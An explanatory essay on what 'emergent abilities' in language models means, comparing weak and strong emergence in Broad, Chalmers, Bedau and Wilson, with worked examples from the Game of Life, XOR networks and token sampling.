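# Emergent abilities in neural networks and the limits of predicting them for a finite investigator

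## What does it mean to call a neural network's ability emergent?

In the simplest sense, an emergent ability of a neural network is something the network can do after training although nobody programmed it to. Most examples come from large language models. Developers train these networks to predict the next word of a text, but the trained networks can also write stories, do arithmetic and produce computer code. Sometimes no engineer expected the network to gain such an ability.

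The philosopher G. H. Lewes introduced the term "emergent" in the 1870s. As Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) recount in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the physicist Philip Anderson made the idea famous a century later with "More Is Different", an essay on how large collections of particles behave in ways one could not guess from the behavior of a few. Language model researchers later adopted the word without agreeing on its meaning. In *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) counted at least four meanings in their field, two of which are opposites.

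### How a network gets its abilities

A neural network is a mathematical function: numbers go in, numbers come out. It consists of many small units. Each unit takes some input numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice of $f$ returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and $b = 0$, the sum is −2, so the unit's output is 0. The units form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Without $f$, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The weights and the offsets $b$ are the network's parameters. Training changes only these parameters and leaves the units and their wiring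 the same.

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a stretch of text, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a guess at which one comes next. Training starts from random weights, so the first guesses are worthless. The training program compares each guess with the token that really came next and computes a loss, which is large when the network gave that token a low probability:

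$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

A procedure called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, roughly $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$ with $\eta$ a small number, and repeats the process with the next piece of text.

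In *microgpt*, a post of February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted everything needed to train and run a small language model into 200 lines of Python, and described whatever larger systems add as a matter of efficiency. According to the summary in The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), the training data are 32,000 names, the vocabulary is 26 letters plus one marker for where a name begins, and the network has 4,192 parameters. Over 1,000 training steps, its loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. The starting value is close to $\ln 27 \approx 3.30$, the loss of a network that gives all 27 tokens equal probability. A loss of 2.37 is equivalent to guessing evenly among $e^{2.37} \approx 11$ tokens, so training has cut the effective choice from 27 to about 11. Nobody typed in a table of which letters tend to follow which, and whatever the network learned about names is stored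 in its parameters.

People design the architecture (the number and arrangement of units) and the training procedure, and they choose the data. Training produces the weights. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the result as billions or trillions of random-seeming numbers, and says developers have to run tests to discover what those numbers can do together.

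The division is not quite this clean. When a model does badly in some area, developers commonly collect or create more data for that area, which Rogers and Luccioni regard as a way of putting human knowledge in by hand. Weights also don't always come from training. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* (2026), Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and collaborators got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to set the weights of a Go-playing network directly. The networks Astra worked on in that project were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and large networks still get their weights from training.

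Developers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it takes. They measure its immediate success by the pretraining loss, the average error of the next-token predictions. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on general text; shorter phases usually follow, such as training on examples of following instructions. As compute, data and parameters grow together, the pretraining loss falls smoothly enough for researchers to fit it with formulas called scaling laws.

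Users care about what a language model can do rather than its loss, so testers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The model's downstream accuracy is the share of problems it gets right. Models with a lower loss tend to score better on many benchmarks, but CSET notes that scores on individual tasks change much less evenly than the loss does.

### One right answer is not an ability

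Suppose a model is asked "What is 345 + 467?" and correctly outputs 812. It may have added the numbers, but the sum may also have appeared in its training text, or an earlier line of the prompt may have instructed it to answer 812 to every question. Testers can find out by varying the question. A model that adds should output 813 when 467 is changed to 468, and 812 again when asked for "the sum of 345 and 467". The claim "this model can add three-digit numbers" is about how often it would be right across all 810,000 ordered pairs of such numbers, although testers will only ever try a sample.

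Calling an ability emergent is also a claim about how the model was prompted. A prompt is the text a user gives a model, and testers often include a few solved examples before the question, a method called few-shot prompting. Changing the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged but can have a large effect on its performance. Rogers and Luccioni cite an evaluation of 30 language models in which every model was sensitive to the prompt's formatting and to the choice and number of examples. Telling a model to "think step by step" can greatly improve its mathematics without further training. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since an untried prompt may work better. CSET concludes that evaluations can generally establish that a capability is present, but not that it is absent.

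Success on a benchmark can also mislead, because language models are trained on so much of the internet that their training data often contain the questions. Rogers and Luccioni point out that even a new test may closely resemble something in the training data, and that there is no good way to check for anything beyond near-exact matches. One way around this is to set problems whose answers nobody knows yet, since the model cannot have memorised them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this at the AI company Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by having the model search real software for undiscovered flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

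### Three things people mean by "emergent"

In its broadest sense, "emergent" means "not programmed". CSET applies the term to every ability and internal property of a deep network, reasoning that people design only the basic structure and the training algorithm. Carlini and colleagues use the same idea when they report that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to attack software, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

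Rogers and Luccioni object, with good reason, to calling an ability emergent because developers did not explicitly train for it. The training data might have held no material relevant to the ability, but they know of no evidence that such abilities exist. Or the data might have held plenty of relevant material without the developers knowing, in which case the ability is unsurprising. Early versions of ChatGPT could produce plausible-looking (though often illegal) chess moves, which is about what one would expect given how many chess games people have posted online. This objection counts against the idea that abilities appear out of nowhere, but it is compatible with the more modest claim that a network can learn an ability nobody programmed into it. For example, a network can learn addition from many worked sums without anyone writing it a rule for carrying the one.

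A narrower meaning has dominated research since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, their paper has more than 5,500 citations. In this usage, the word suggests that an ability appears suddenly, or at least that nobody could have predicted it from the results of smaller models. The standard example is three-digit addition, for which *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the scoring method.

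"Emergent" can also mean "not reducible to the parts", the sense philosophers and physicists had in mind. This sense has several versions, from mild to strong. In the mildest, nobody can tell what the whole will do by looking at the parts one at a time, which is true of ant colonies, stock markets and almost any neural network. In the strongest, even complete knowledge of the parts would not be enough to deduce what the whole does.

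Krakauer and colleagues defend something in between. For them a system shows emergence when a new and much shorter description becomes good enough to predict it, as engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and mass without tracking a single molecule. Their candidate example among networks is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello and which seems to have formed an internal representation of the board. No increase in scale was involved. (Another group took the same network's inner workings to be a large bag of rules of thumb, so even this case is unsettled.)

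An ability can be unprogrammed without being sudden or unpredictable. For example, nobody programs a language model to add three-digit numbers, even if it learns to do so well. If its developers had trained twenty models of steadily increasing size, and accuracy had risen by five points each time, they could have predicted each result by extending the line through the earlier ones. The largest model's ability to add would then be neither sudden nor unpredictable, but it would still be unprogrammed. Something like this may be true of the real curve. CSET reports that when researchers gave partial credit for individual digits, the jump became a smooth rise, though the ability was unprogrammed under either scoring method.

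An ability can be emergent even if it is deducible from the network's parts. If the weights and the wording of the question are fixed, and the output is always the most probable token, then the reply to "What is 345 + 467?" follows from a long series of multiplications, additions and applications of $f$. A clerk could work it out by hand, given enough paper and a great many lifetimes. Repeating this for the other 809,999 sums and counting the correct replies would give the model's accuracy at three-digit addition, which is therefore completely determined by the weights and the questions. We might still want a clearer explanation of how the network carries digits, but the accuracy is deducible without one.

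Suddenness also does not imply irreducibility. Krakauer and colleagues observe that a program that works only once its last piece is in place will also improve abruptly when that piece is added, and they see no reason to call the improvement emergent.

### Who has to be surprised?

Whether an ability is unexpected depends on who is trying to predict it. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and every force in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. The equivalent for neural networks is an unbounded reasoner, which has unlimited computation and knows all the low-level facts: the code, the random starting weights, the training data in their exact order and the text of any prompt. A finite investigator is any person, research team or machine with limited time, memory, computation and test data. A company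 with the largest data centre in the world is a finite investigator, and so is GPT-6 Astra when it examines another network's weights.

A finite investigator and the unbounded reasoner differ even on Karpathy's toy model. An ordinary computer can run all 1,000 of its training steps, so in that respect the finite investigator does as well as the unbounded reasoner. But there are about $4 \times 10^{22}$ strings of sixteen letters, and checking the network's response to each one would take more than a million years at a billion strings a second. Unlike the unbounded reasoner, who has the complete list of responses, a finite investigator can only check a sample and hope that the rest are similar.

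A finite investigator may fail to predict a large model's abilities before training, with only the code and the data, and may still not know them after training, with access to every weight. After the release of GPT-4, researchers needed almost a year to design and carry out one set of trials on whether it helped people plan biological attacks. CSET adds that nobody can predict a capability they did not think to measure.

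CSET concludes that unexpected abilities are neither magical nor inexplicable, and that people simply have a limited capacity to predict them. A footnote says that the strong kind of emergence certainly does not apply to deep learning. That may well be right, but the explainer gives no argument for it, and one is needed. Trained networks have surprised people, but it remains to be settled whether they must surprise the finite investigator, or even the unbounded reasoner. If a trained network could surprise even the unbounded reasoner, its abilities would be mysterious in principle. If it must surprise only finite investigators, the mystery comes from their limits, and one can ask how far better methods would extend those limits. If it need not surprise either, the surprises so far came from tests that nobody ran and formulas that nobody had yet worked out.

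## How do weak and strong emergence differ?

Roughly, a property of a whole is strongly emergent if even the unbounded reasoner could not deduce it from the facts about the parts. It is weakly emergent if the unbounded reasoner could deduce it, but the step from parts to whole is still surprising or laborious. Philosophers have defined both ideas precisely in several ways, and how an example is classified sometimes depends on the definition used.

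### Broad's table salt

The idea of strong emergence comes partly from an old dispute about living things. Mechanists believed that an organism's behaviour follows from the physics and chemistry of its materials. Vitalists believed that organisms contain an extra ingredient that non-living matter lacks, often called an entelechy. The philosopher C. D. Broad thought both sides had overlooked a third possibility. He suggested in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925) that organisms might contain only ordinary materials and yet behave in ways that nobody could have worked out from studying those materials elsewhere.

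Broad's definition covers any whole made of parts A, B and C in some arrangement R. The whole's characteristic properties are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes with a different arrangement. Broad still thought that the properties depend on the parts and their arrangement. Silver and chlorine in the right proportions and structure always make something with the properties of silver chloride, and nothing else has those properties. But a chemist would have to examine some silver chloride to find out what they are.

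Broad explained why someone who knows everything about the parts may still be unable to predict the whole. A prediction requires knowing both how the parts act separately and how their separate actions combine, and these are independent pieces of information. If one tap puts ten litres a minute into a tank and another puts in five, it doesn't follow that the two together put in fifteen. They will probably deliver less if they share a pipe. Anyone who confidently answers "fifteen" is relying on experience with other taps. In mechanics such experience is enough, because physicists have found one rule for combining forces and checked it in very different systems. Someone who has studied springs and wheels elsewhere can therefore predict how a clock will run without ever having seen one.

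Chemistry looked different to Broad, who wrote that, as far as anyone knew at the time, even the most complete knowledge of sodium, chlorine and their other compounds would not be enough to deduce how common salt behaves. He did not offer salt as a conclusive example, because he thought it an open question whether his definition applied to anything in chemistry. He imagined a "mathematical archangel", similar to the unbounded reasoner, who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms directly. Even the archangel would need a sample of silver chloride to learn its properties if chemistry is emergent, but if chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could predict everything about ammonia except what it smells like.

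Salt has not held up well as an example. As an encyclopedia entry also titled *Emergence* recounts, physicists began in the late 1920s to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics, and claims of emergence in chemistry came to an end. A small calculation shows how far one can get from the separate elements. Removing the outer electron from a lone sodium atom takes about 5.14 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single atoms). A lone chlorine atom releases about 3.61 electronvolts when it gains an electron. Moving an electron from one to the other therefore costs about 1.53 electronvolts, and it leaves two ions with opposite charges. Their attraction releases about $1.44/r$ electronvolts if they come within $r$ nanometres of each other, so the whole exchange pays for itself when

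$$5.14 - 3.61 - \frac{1.44}{r} < 0, \quad \text{that is, when } r < 0.94$$

The two elements should therefore combine. Every number in the argument comes from sodium alone, from chlorine alone, or from a law that covers all electric charges. Quantum mechanics accounts for the first two numbers and for why the ions in a salt crystal settle about 0.28 nanometres apart instead of collapsing into each other.

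*The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* treats the story that quantum mechanics alone brought down Broad's school as a myth. Some of chemistry still does not follow strictly from quantum mechanics, which calculates how a molecule behaves from its Hamiltonian, an expression for its total energy. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, points out that compounds with the same atoms in different structures have identical Hamiltonians, so the structure does not strictly follow from the theory. Broad's chapter mentions one such pair, acetone and propionaldehyde. Still, Broad rested his case on the claim that nobody knew how to deduce a compound's properties from those of its elements, and for salt that is no longer true.

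### New laws or no new laws

Chalmers (2002), not Broad, divided emergence into strong and weak. He did so in *Varieties of Emergence* because he thought people at the same conference were using one word for two quite different things. He calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it "are not deducible even in principle" from truths about the low level. He calls it weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the low level. Only the weak definition depends on what someone who knew those principles would expect.

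Chalmers's definition of strong emergence is stricter than Broad's. Broad's archangel has to predict the behaviour of silver chloride from facts about other substances, while Chalmers's reasoner can use all the low-level truths, including the position of every atom in this lump of silver chloride at every moment. A property may be emergent on Broad's definition simply because the parts do something new in this arrangement. For it to be strongly emergent on Chalmers's definition, the reasoner must be unable to deduce it even after knowing everything the parts do.

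Strong and weak emergence are worth distinguishing because they have opposite consequences for physics. A strongly emergent property would be a high-level property that always accompanies a certain arrangement of particles, but that nobody could deduce from the particles and the laws of physics. The connection would therefore need its own law, which would be fundamental because it would not follow from the others. Without that law, the same arrangement of particles could exist without the property. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Weak emergence needs no new laws. A property that is unexpected but deducible already follows from the existing laws, and discovering it shows how much simple laws can produce.

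### A world with one rule

Cellular automata are Chalmers's main illustration of weak emergence. The best known is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in the 1960s. It has no players. It takes place on an unlimited square grid whose cells are each either alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step, all the cells change together according to one rule:

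- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise stays dead.

Three living cells form a vertical line on an otherwise empty grid. The top and bottom cells have one living neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells to its left and right each have three living neighbours, so they come alive. The line is now horizontal, and the same rules make it vertical again at the next step.

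Two patterns of five living cells behave very differently:

```
glider, step 0     glider, step 4     R pentomino

  . O . .            . . . .            . O O
  . . O .            . . O .            O O .
  O O O .            . . . O            . O .
  . . . .            . O O O
```

After four steps, the glider has its original shape again, one cell further along the diagonal. Because the rule is the same everywhere and the rest of the grid is empty, every further four steps must have the same result. So we know, without running the other 3,999,996 steps, that the glider will be a million cells away after 4,000,000. Yet the rule contains no mention of movement, and someone who had only read it might well not expect moving patterns. Chalmers therefore counts gliders as weakly emergent, not strongly emergent.

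Life can also illustrate a case that Chalmers places between the two. Suppose a programmer secretly adds a line to the program that kills every cell inside a ring whenever twenty gliders form one. A reasoner who knows Conway's rule and the starting grid will predict every step correctly until the first ring forms, and will then go wrong. A reasoner who has a recording of every cell at every step can find the gliders, the ring and the deaths in it.

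In this intermediate sort of emergence, high-level facts follow from all the low-level facts throughout space and time, but not from the low-level laws and the initial conditions. Philosophers call the extra rule a configurational law because it takes effect only in certain configurations, and they call its influence on the individual parts downward causation. One could object that the extra rule is just a more complicated low-level rule, since it could be written out cell by cell. Chalmers accepts this but replies that the simple rules that hold elsewhere still don't fully describe what happens in these configurations.

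He considers configurational laws coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for them. His best candidate comes from some interpretations of quantum mechanics, in which a particle's wave obeys one equation nearly all the time and a different law whenever a "measurement" happens. If a measurement has to involve a large-scale arrangement, such as laboratory apparatus, then the law for measurements is configurational.

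Broad's two chemical examples fall into different categories. If he had been right about salt, the archangel could still have deduced its behaviour from a complete record of the particles' movements, so salt would have been an intermediate case. If Broad was right about smells, the archangel could not deduce the smell of ammonia even from that record, which would make the smell strongly emergent in Chalmers's full sense.

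### Nothing quicker than running it

The R pentomino also has five living cells, but its first few steps are little guide to the rest. It spreads irregularly, leaves debris behind, and throws off gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the number of living cells keeps rising without limit is to run it. Bedau (1997) reports in *Weak Emergence* that the pattern settles down after 1,103 steps, and that what remains, apart from escaped gliders, just fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

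Bedau built his definition of weak emergence around cases like this. A state P of a system S whose microdynamic is D is weakly emergent if P "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". Each term has a particular meaning:

- The microdynamic is the rule by which the small parts change from one moment to the next. In Life it is Conway's rule.
- The external conditions are whatever the microdynamic does not settle. For a closed system without randomness, like Life, they are just the starting state. An open system also has outside influences, and a random system has chance events, and Bedau counts each of these as an external condition too.
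- P is a macrostate, a property of the whole system that consists entirely of the states of its parts. "Never has more than a million living cells" is an example, because the individual cells settle whether it is true.
- To derive P by simulation is to start from the external conditions, apply the microdynamic again and again, and check whether P holds.

Any system of this kind can be simulated, so the word "only" restricts weak emergence to cases where there is no shorter way to get the result. By contrast, Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* describes a variant of Life, which he calls Spreading Life, where there is a shorter way. A dead cell comes alive if it has at least one living neighbour, and living cells never die. A single living cell therefore becomes a square that grows by one cell on each side at every step, and after $n$ steps it contains $(2n+1)^2$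 cells. After 1,103 steps, the time the R pentomino takes to settle in ordinary Life, that is $2207^2 = 4{,}870{,}849$ cells. The formula is as easy to use for a billion steps as for ten, whereas the work of a simulation grows with the number of steps.

Bedau insists that this distinction is metaphysical and does not depend on what humans know. P is weakly emergent if every derivation of it is a simulation, whether or not anyone has found a derivation. If someone discovered a shortcut for deriving the fate of the R pentomino, that would show that its fate had never been weakly emergent. Extra computing power makes no difference either, because even Bedau's Laplacian "supercalculator", though far faster than any human, would still have to work through all 1,103 steps.

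The unbounded reasoner can derive every property that is weakly emergent in this sense, because it can simulate as much as necessary. A finite investigator can sometimes do the same. Updating every cell in a 51-by-109 region for 1,103 steps takes about six million applications of the rule, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. The need to simulate becomes a serious obstacle only when the system is large or the number of steps is enormous.

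A more awkward problem is that Bedau, as he admits, cannot prove that the R pentomino has no shortcut, and such a proof may not exist. He replies that claims of this kind often have good empirical support without a proof. That is partly fair, but the evidence is that nobody has found a shortcut, which would also be true if one existed and was very hard to find. So even if the definition doesn't depend on what anyone knows, judging whether a particular pattern meets it does.

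In the later paper, Bedau relaxes the boundary and allows for degrees. Some properties have a shortcut in principle, but it is useless in practice and everyone has to simulate. He treats these as a slightly weaker kind of emergence. Others need a simulation that is infinite or too long for anyone to carry out, and he treats these as a slightly stronger kind. In his central case, which lies between them, no shortcut exists but a finite and feasible simulation does.

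### Is strong emergence magic?

Bedau wanted weak emergence to replace strong emergence, which he thought "uncomfortably like magic". He was criticizing the version that the philosopher Timothy O'Connor defended in 1994. In that version, an emergent property depends on the properties of the parts, but no part has it, it is not simply a matter of how the parts fit together, and it directly influences what the parts do. Bedau grants that this is logically possible. But he objects that the influence, by definition, cannot come from adding up what the parts can do, and he sees no account of where else it could come from.

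Bedau also thought strong emergence had no use in science. He noticed that its defenders, such as O'Connor, kept citing the same few papers by Michael Polanyi on embryonic cells and Roger Sperry on consciousness, most of them about twenty-five years old. He took this as a sign that no active research programme depended on the idea. Weak emergence, by contrast, came up constantly in research on chaos, artificial life and neural networks.

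The second complaint is much better than the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains that the basic equations of physics take forces or energies as inputs and do not specify in advance which ones exist. A force that appeared only in certain complex arrangements would be an unwelcome addition, but physicists could put it into the equations like any other. Explanations of gravity also end at some point with a law that physicists simply state. But defenders of strong emergence lack evidence that such forces exist. The entry quotes the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, who found "not a scintilla" of it.

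Neither complaint applies directly to everything Chalmers calls strong emergence. His definition requires that nobody could deduce the high-level truths from the low-level ones, but it does not require the high level to affect the low level. If particles determined a property through a special law, and the property had no effect on them, it would meet his definition and avoid Bedau's worry about mysterious influences, though the law would still need evidence.

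### Two kinds of weak emergence

Chalmers and Bedau mean different things by "weak emergence", although Chalmers recommends Bedau's paper as a good discussion of it. Chalmers uses the term for phenomena that are unexpected, while Bedau uses it for phenomena that can be derived only by simulation. A phenomenon can have either feature without the other.

A lone glider is weakly emergent in the unexpectedness sense only. Its existence may surprise somebody who has just read the rule, but its whole future follows from four steps and a little thought. One might say that those four steps are themselves a simulation. They are, but a very short one, and it answers questions about step 4,000,000 as easily as about step 4. (Whether a random scatter of living cells will soon produce a glider is another matter. Bedau thinks that in most cases one does have to simulate to find that out.)

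Conversely, a fact can be weakly emergent without being surprising. If a large area of the grid is filled at random, then as far as anyone knows, only a simulation can settle whether the number of living cells after 500 steps will be odd or even. The answer is therefore probably weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, but nobody would be surprised to learn that the number was even. Bedau accepts that his definition includes countless dull facts of this kind. He even allows that a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent relative to the knife's molecules.

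Another of Bedau's variants of Life shows the same thing on a larger scale. In 2-2 Life, a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly two of its neighbours are alive now. Almost any starting pattern turns into a chaotic "slime" of living and dead cells that spreads without end. After a few trials, anyone can predict that the next random pattern will do this too. But as far as anyone can tell, the only way to find out which cells will be alive at step 500 is to run the simulation.

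Chalmers leaves open what "unexpected" means, and the difference between the two senses depends on it. If it only means that nobody knew the answer beforehand, then the parity of the living cells is also unexpected, and most of Bedau's cases are emergent in Chalmers's sense too. If it means that the answer goes against what people would have guessed, the two senses remain far apart. Both readings depend on someone's expectations, so one can argue about whether Chalmers's kind of emergence is only in the mind. Experienced Life players are no longer surprised by gliders, but their experience doesn't affect whether there is a shortcut for predicting the R pentomino.

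### Wilson's causal powers

A different approach defines emergence by what things can cause, rather than by deduction or surprise. Suppose a woman is thirsty and reaches for a glass of water. Her thirst depends on the state of her brain, and that brain state seems to be enough on its own to make her arm move, so it is hard to see what the thirst itself could add. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim concluded that the thirst must be the brain state. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues that there are exactly two ways the thirst could be distinct from the brain state and still have effects.

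Her definitions rely on the idea of a power, by which she means only the contribution that a feature makes to what a thing can bring about. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, and falls when dropped because it has mass, so those two features give it different powers. Now take a higher-level feature S, such as the thirst, that depends on a lower-level feature P, such as the brain state, at the same time:

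- S is strongly emergent if it has at least one power that is not identical with any power of P.
- S is weakly emergent if it has some of the powers of P, but not all of them, and no others.

If the thirst is strongly emergent, it can do something that the brain state cannot, and some physical events have no sufficient physical cause. Critics object that any such power would belong to the brain state. If the thirst is weakly emergent, it moves the arm by a power it shares with the brain state. Only one power is at work, so this is not like two stones breaking the same window at the same moment. The thirst is still distinct from the brain state because it has fewer powers. It may even explain the movement better, since the woman would still have reached for the glass if her thirst had involved a slightly different pattern of brain activity.

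The glider shows how having fewer powers can be informative. Its exact arrangement of cells determines which cells will be alive at the next step. Being a glider of this orientation, in any of its four phases, doesn't determine that, but it does ensure that the same shape will reappear one cell further along the diagonal four steps later. Being a glider is therefore a plausible case of weak emergence on Wilson's definition, which doesn't depend on whether anybody finds gliders surprising or whether there is a shortcut to predicting them.

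Wilson's strong emergence also differs from Chalmers's. The secret rule about rings of gliders would probably satisfy both definitions, because the ring has a power that Conway's rule does not give to its cells, and nobody could deduce the effect from that rule and the starting grid. But Chalmers would also call a property strongly emergent if it had no effects, as long as nobody could deduce it even from a complete record of the low-level facts. Wilson would not call such a property weakly or strongly emergent, because it would have no powers.

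## Can anything a computer does be strongly emergent?

In Chalmers's sense, probably not, because a complete record of a computation is already a deduction of its result. The argument has three premises:

- The program, the stored state and the input together fix every step.
- Written out in order, the steps form a derivation of the output, because each one follows from earlier ones by a rule of the program.
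- What a computer does consists of its outputs.

Anyone who has the program, the stored state and the input can deduce what the computer will do, given enough time. Its behavior is therefore not strongly emergent, because strongly emergent behavior can't be deduced even in principle.

Bedau spells out this kind of derivation in a footnote. Let $C_0$ be the starting state of all the parts, $D$ the rule that changes them, and $E_i$ whatever reaches the system from outside at step $i$. Then

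$$C_{i+1} = D(C_i, E_i)$$

After $t$ steps, $C_t$ settles whether the property in question holds. For a language model, $D$ is the program's arithmetic, the stored state includes the weights, and the prompt comes from outside. (Because of the halting problem, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but every finite stretch of a run still has a derivation.)

### Three units, then seven billion weights

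XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit that fires when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$ cannot compute it. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so $\theta$ is at least 0. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ each exceed $\theta$. Their sum then also exceeds $\theta$, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

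Three units are enough. Unit $h_1$ fires (outputs 1) if $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 0.5, unit $h_2$ fires if $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.5, and the output unit fires if $h_1 - h_2$ exceeds 0.5.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1+x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1-h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Working out each row takes one addition, one subtraction and three comparisons. With all four rows, we can deduce the network's whole ability from its units and wiring, although no unit could do XOR alone. In a 1990 note attached to his paper, Chalmers calls the properties of XOR an obvious consequence of its parts. He also lists "connectionist" networks (an older name for neural networks) among the systems whose behaviour can be deduced, though perhaps with great difficulty.

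To produce one token, a language model uses each weight in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion operations per token. A clerk who did one operation a second without stopping would need about 440 years for the first token and about 44,000 years for a reply of a hundred tokens. Most of the work would look like the table above, with longer sums and more decimal places. Each extra unit adds lines to the derivation, but it remains a derivation however long it gets.

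### Does the program come from outside physics?

Ellis and Drossel (2019), in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, reach the opposite conclusion. They dispute the premise that the existing state fixes each step. A transistor lets current through only if the voltage on its gate is above a threshold. That voltage keeps changing, and each change alters the equation that governs the electrons, so their starting positions alone are not enough to predict where they will go. The machine code sets the voltage, so the electrons take different routes when the computer runs a chess program than when it simulates airflow over wings. Ellis and Drossel conclude that the program, an abstract thing, has causal power over the electrons, and that physics alone is incomplete. A related paper, *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020), calls this "a convincing case of strong emergence"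 in Chalmers's sense, because the physics by itself does not yield the program's branching logic.

Chalmers's reasoner has the low-level facts as well as the laws. No law of electricity contains a sorting routine, but the facts include the charges that store the program in memory. The voltage on one gate comes from other transistors and ultimately from a disk, a keyboard or a network cable. When a referee pressed this point, Ellis and Drossel agreed that every input has a physical counterpart at every level. They replied that the logic is still in charge, since a different algorithm would produce different electron flows. It would, but loading a different algorithm changes the stored charges, so the comparison doesn't show that the algorithm does anything beyond what the charges do.

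They also concede most of what the argument needs. Once the program and its data are in memory, they write, the outcome is "uniquely determined" at every later time, provided the program halts. They allow that someone might logically deduce a sorting algorithm from the hardware and its electron flows, the kind of deduction that Chalmers's definition concerns. They do establish that the state of a computer before anyone loads the program does not determine what it will do afterwards.

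Their other examples also involve something that arrives from outside the computer. An aircraft's landing computer receives wind and height readings during the flight, a neural network's weights depend on which training examples it gets and in what order, and a cosmic ray can flip a stored bit. *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) similarly describes the user as a part of the computer's environment that feeds in information. Bedau's $E_i$ includes all of these influences, and the unbounded reasoner already has the prompt and the training data.

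Ellis and Drossel also make a more fundamental objection. They argue that nobody has derived a transistor's behaviour from the basic equation for its ions and electrons without a series of approximations that bring in ideas from outside that equation. They quote the physicist A. J. Leggett, who thought such derivations were impossible in principle and gave Ohm's law as an example. If he was right, transistors may be strongly emergent relative to their electrons. But the same reasoning would apply to electric kettles, which also depend on Ohm's law, so the result isn't specific to software. A neural network's abilities would still follow from the arithmetic that the transistors carry out.

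### Random numbers and rounding

Language models look like a better counterexample, because the same prompt can produce different replies. Much of this variation is deliberate, because the program usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the draw with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Laid end to end, these fill the line from 0 to 1. The program takes a number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose segment contains it. For example, 0.47 selects the third token, whose segment runs from 0.3 to 0.6.

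The number normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed procedure that turns a starting value, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model must give identical replies if they have the same weights, prompt and seed, and if their arithmetic is exactly repeatable. Both copies compute the same probabilities and draw the same number, so they select the same token. Both add it to the text, so they start the next step in the same state. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a setting, already available to users, that gives each request its own seed so that even randomly drawn replies are repeatable.

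An engineer could instead take the random numbers from a radioactive source. On the standard view of quantum mechanics, nobody could then predict the reply from the earlier state of the world. But if the engineer records the numbers, the reply follows from the weights, the prompt and the record, which is an external condition in Bedau's terms.

One might object that a reasoner who has to wait for the record is hardly predicting anything. Bedau admits that such systems are predictable "only 'in principle'", because nobody has the record in advance. Still, the unpredictable event is the decay of an atom, a very low-level event, and given the number 0.47, the choice of the third token is fully explained.

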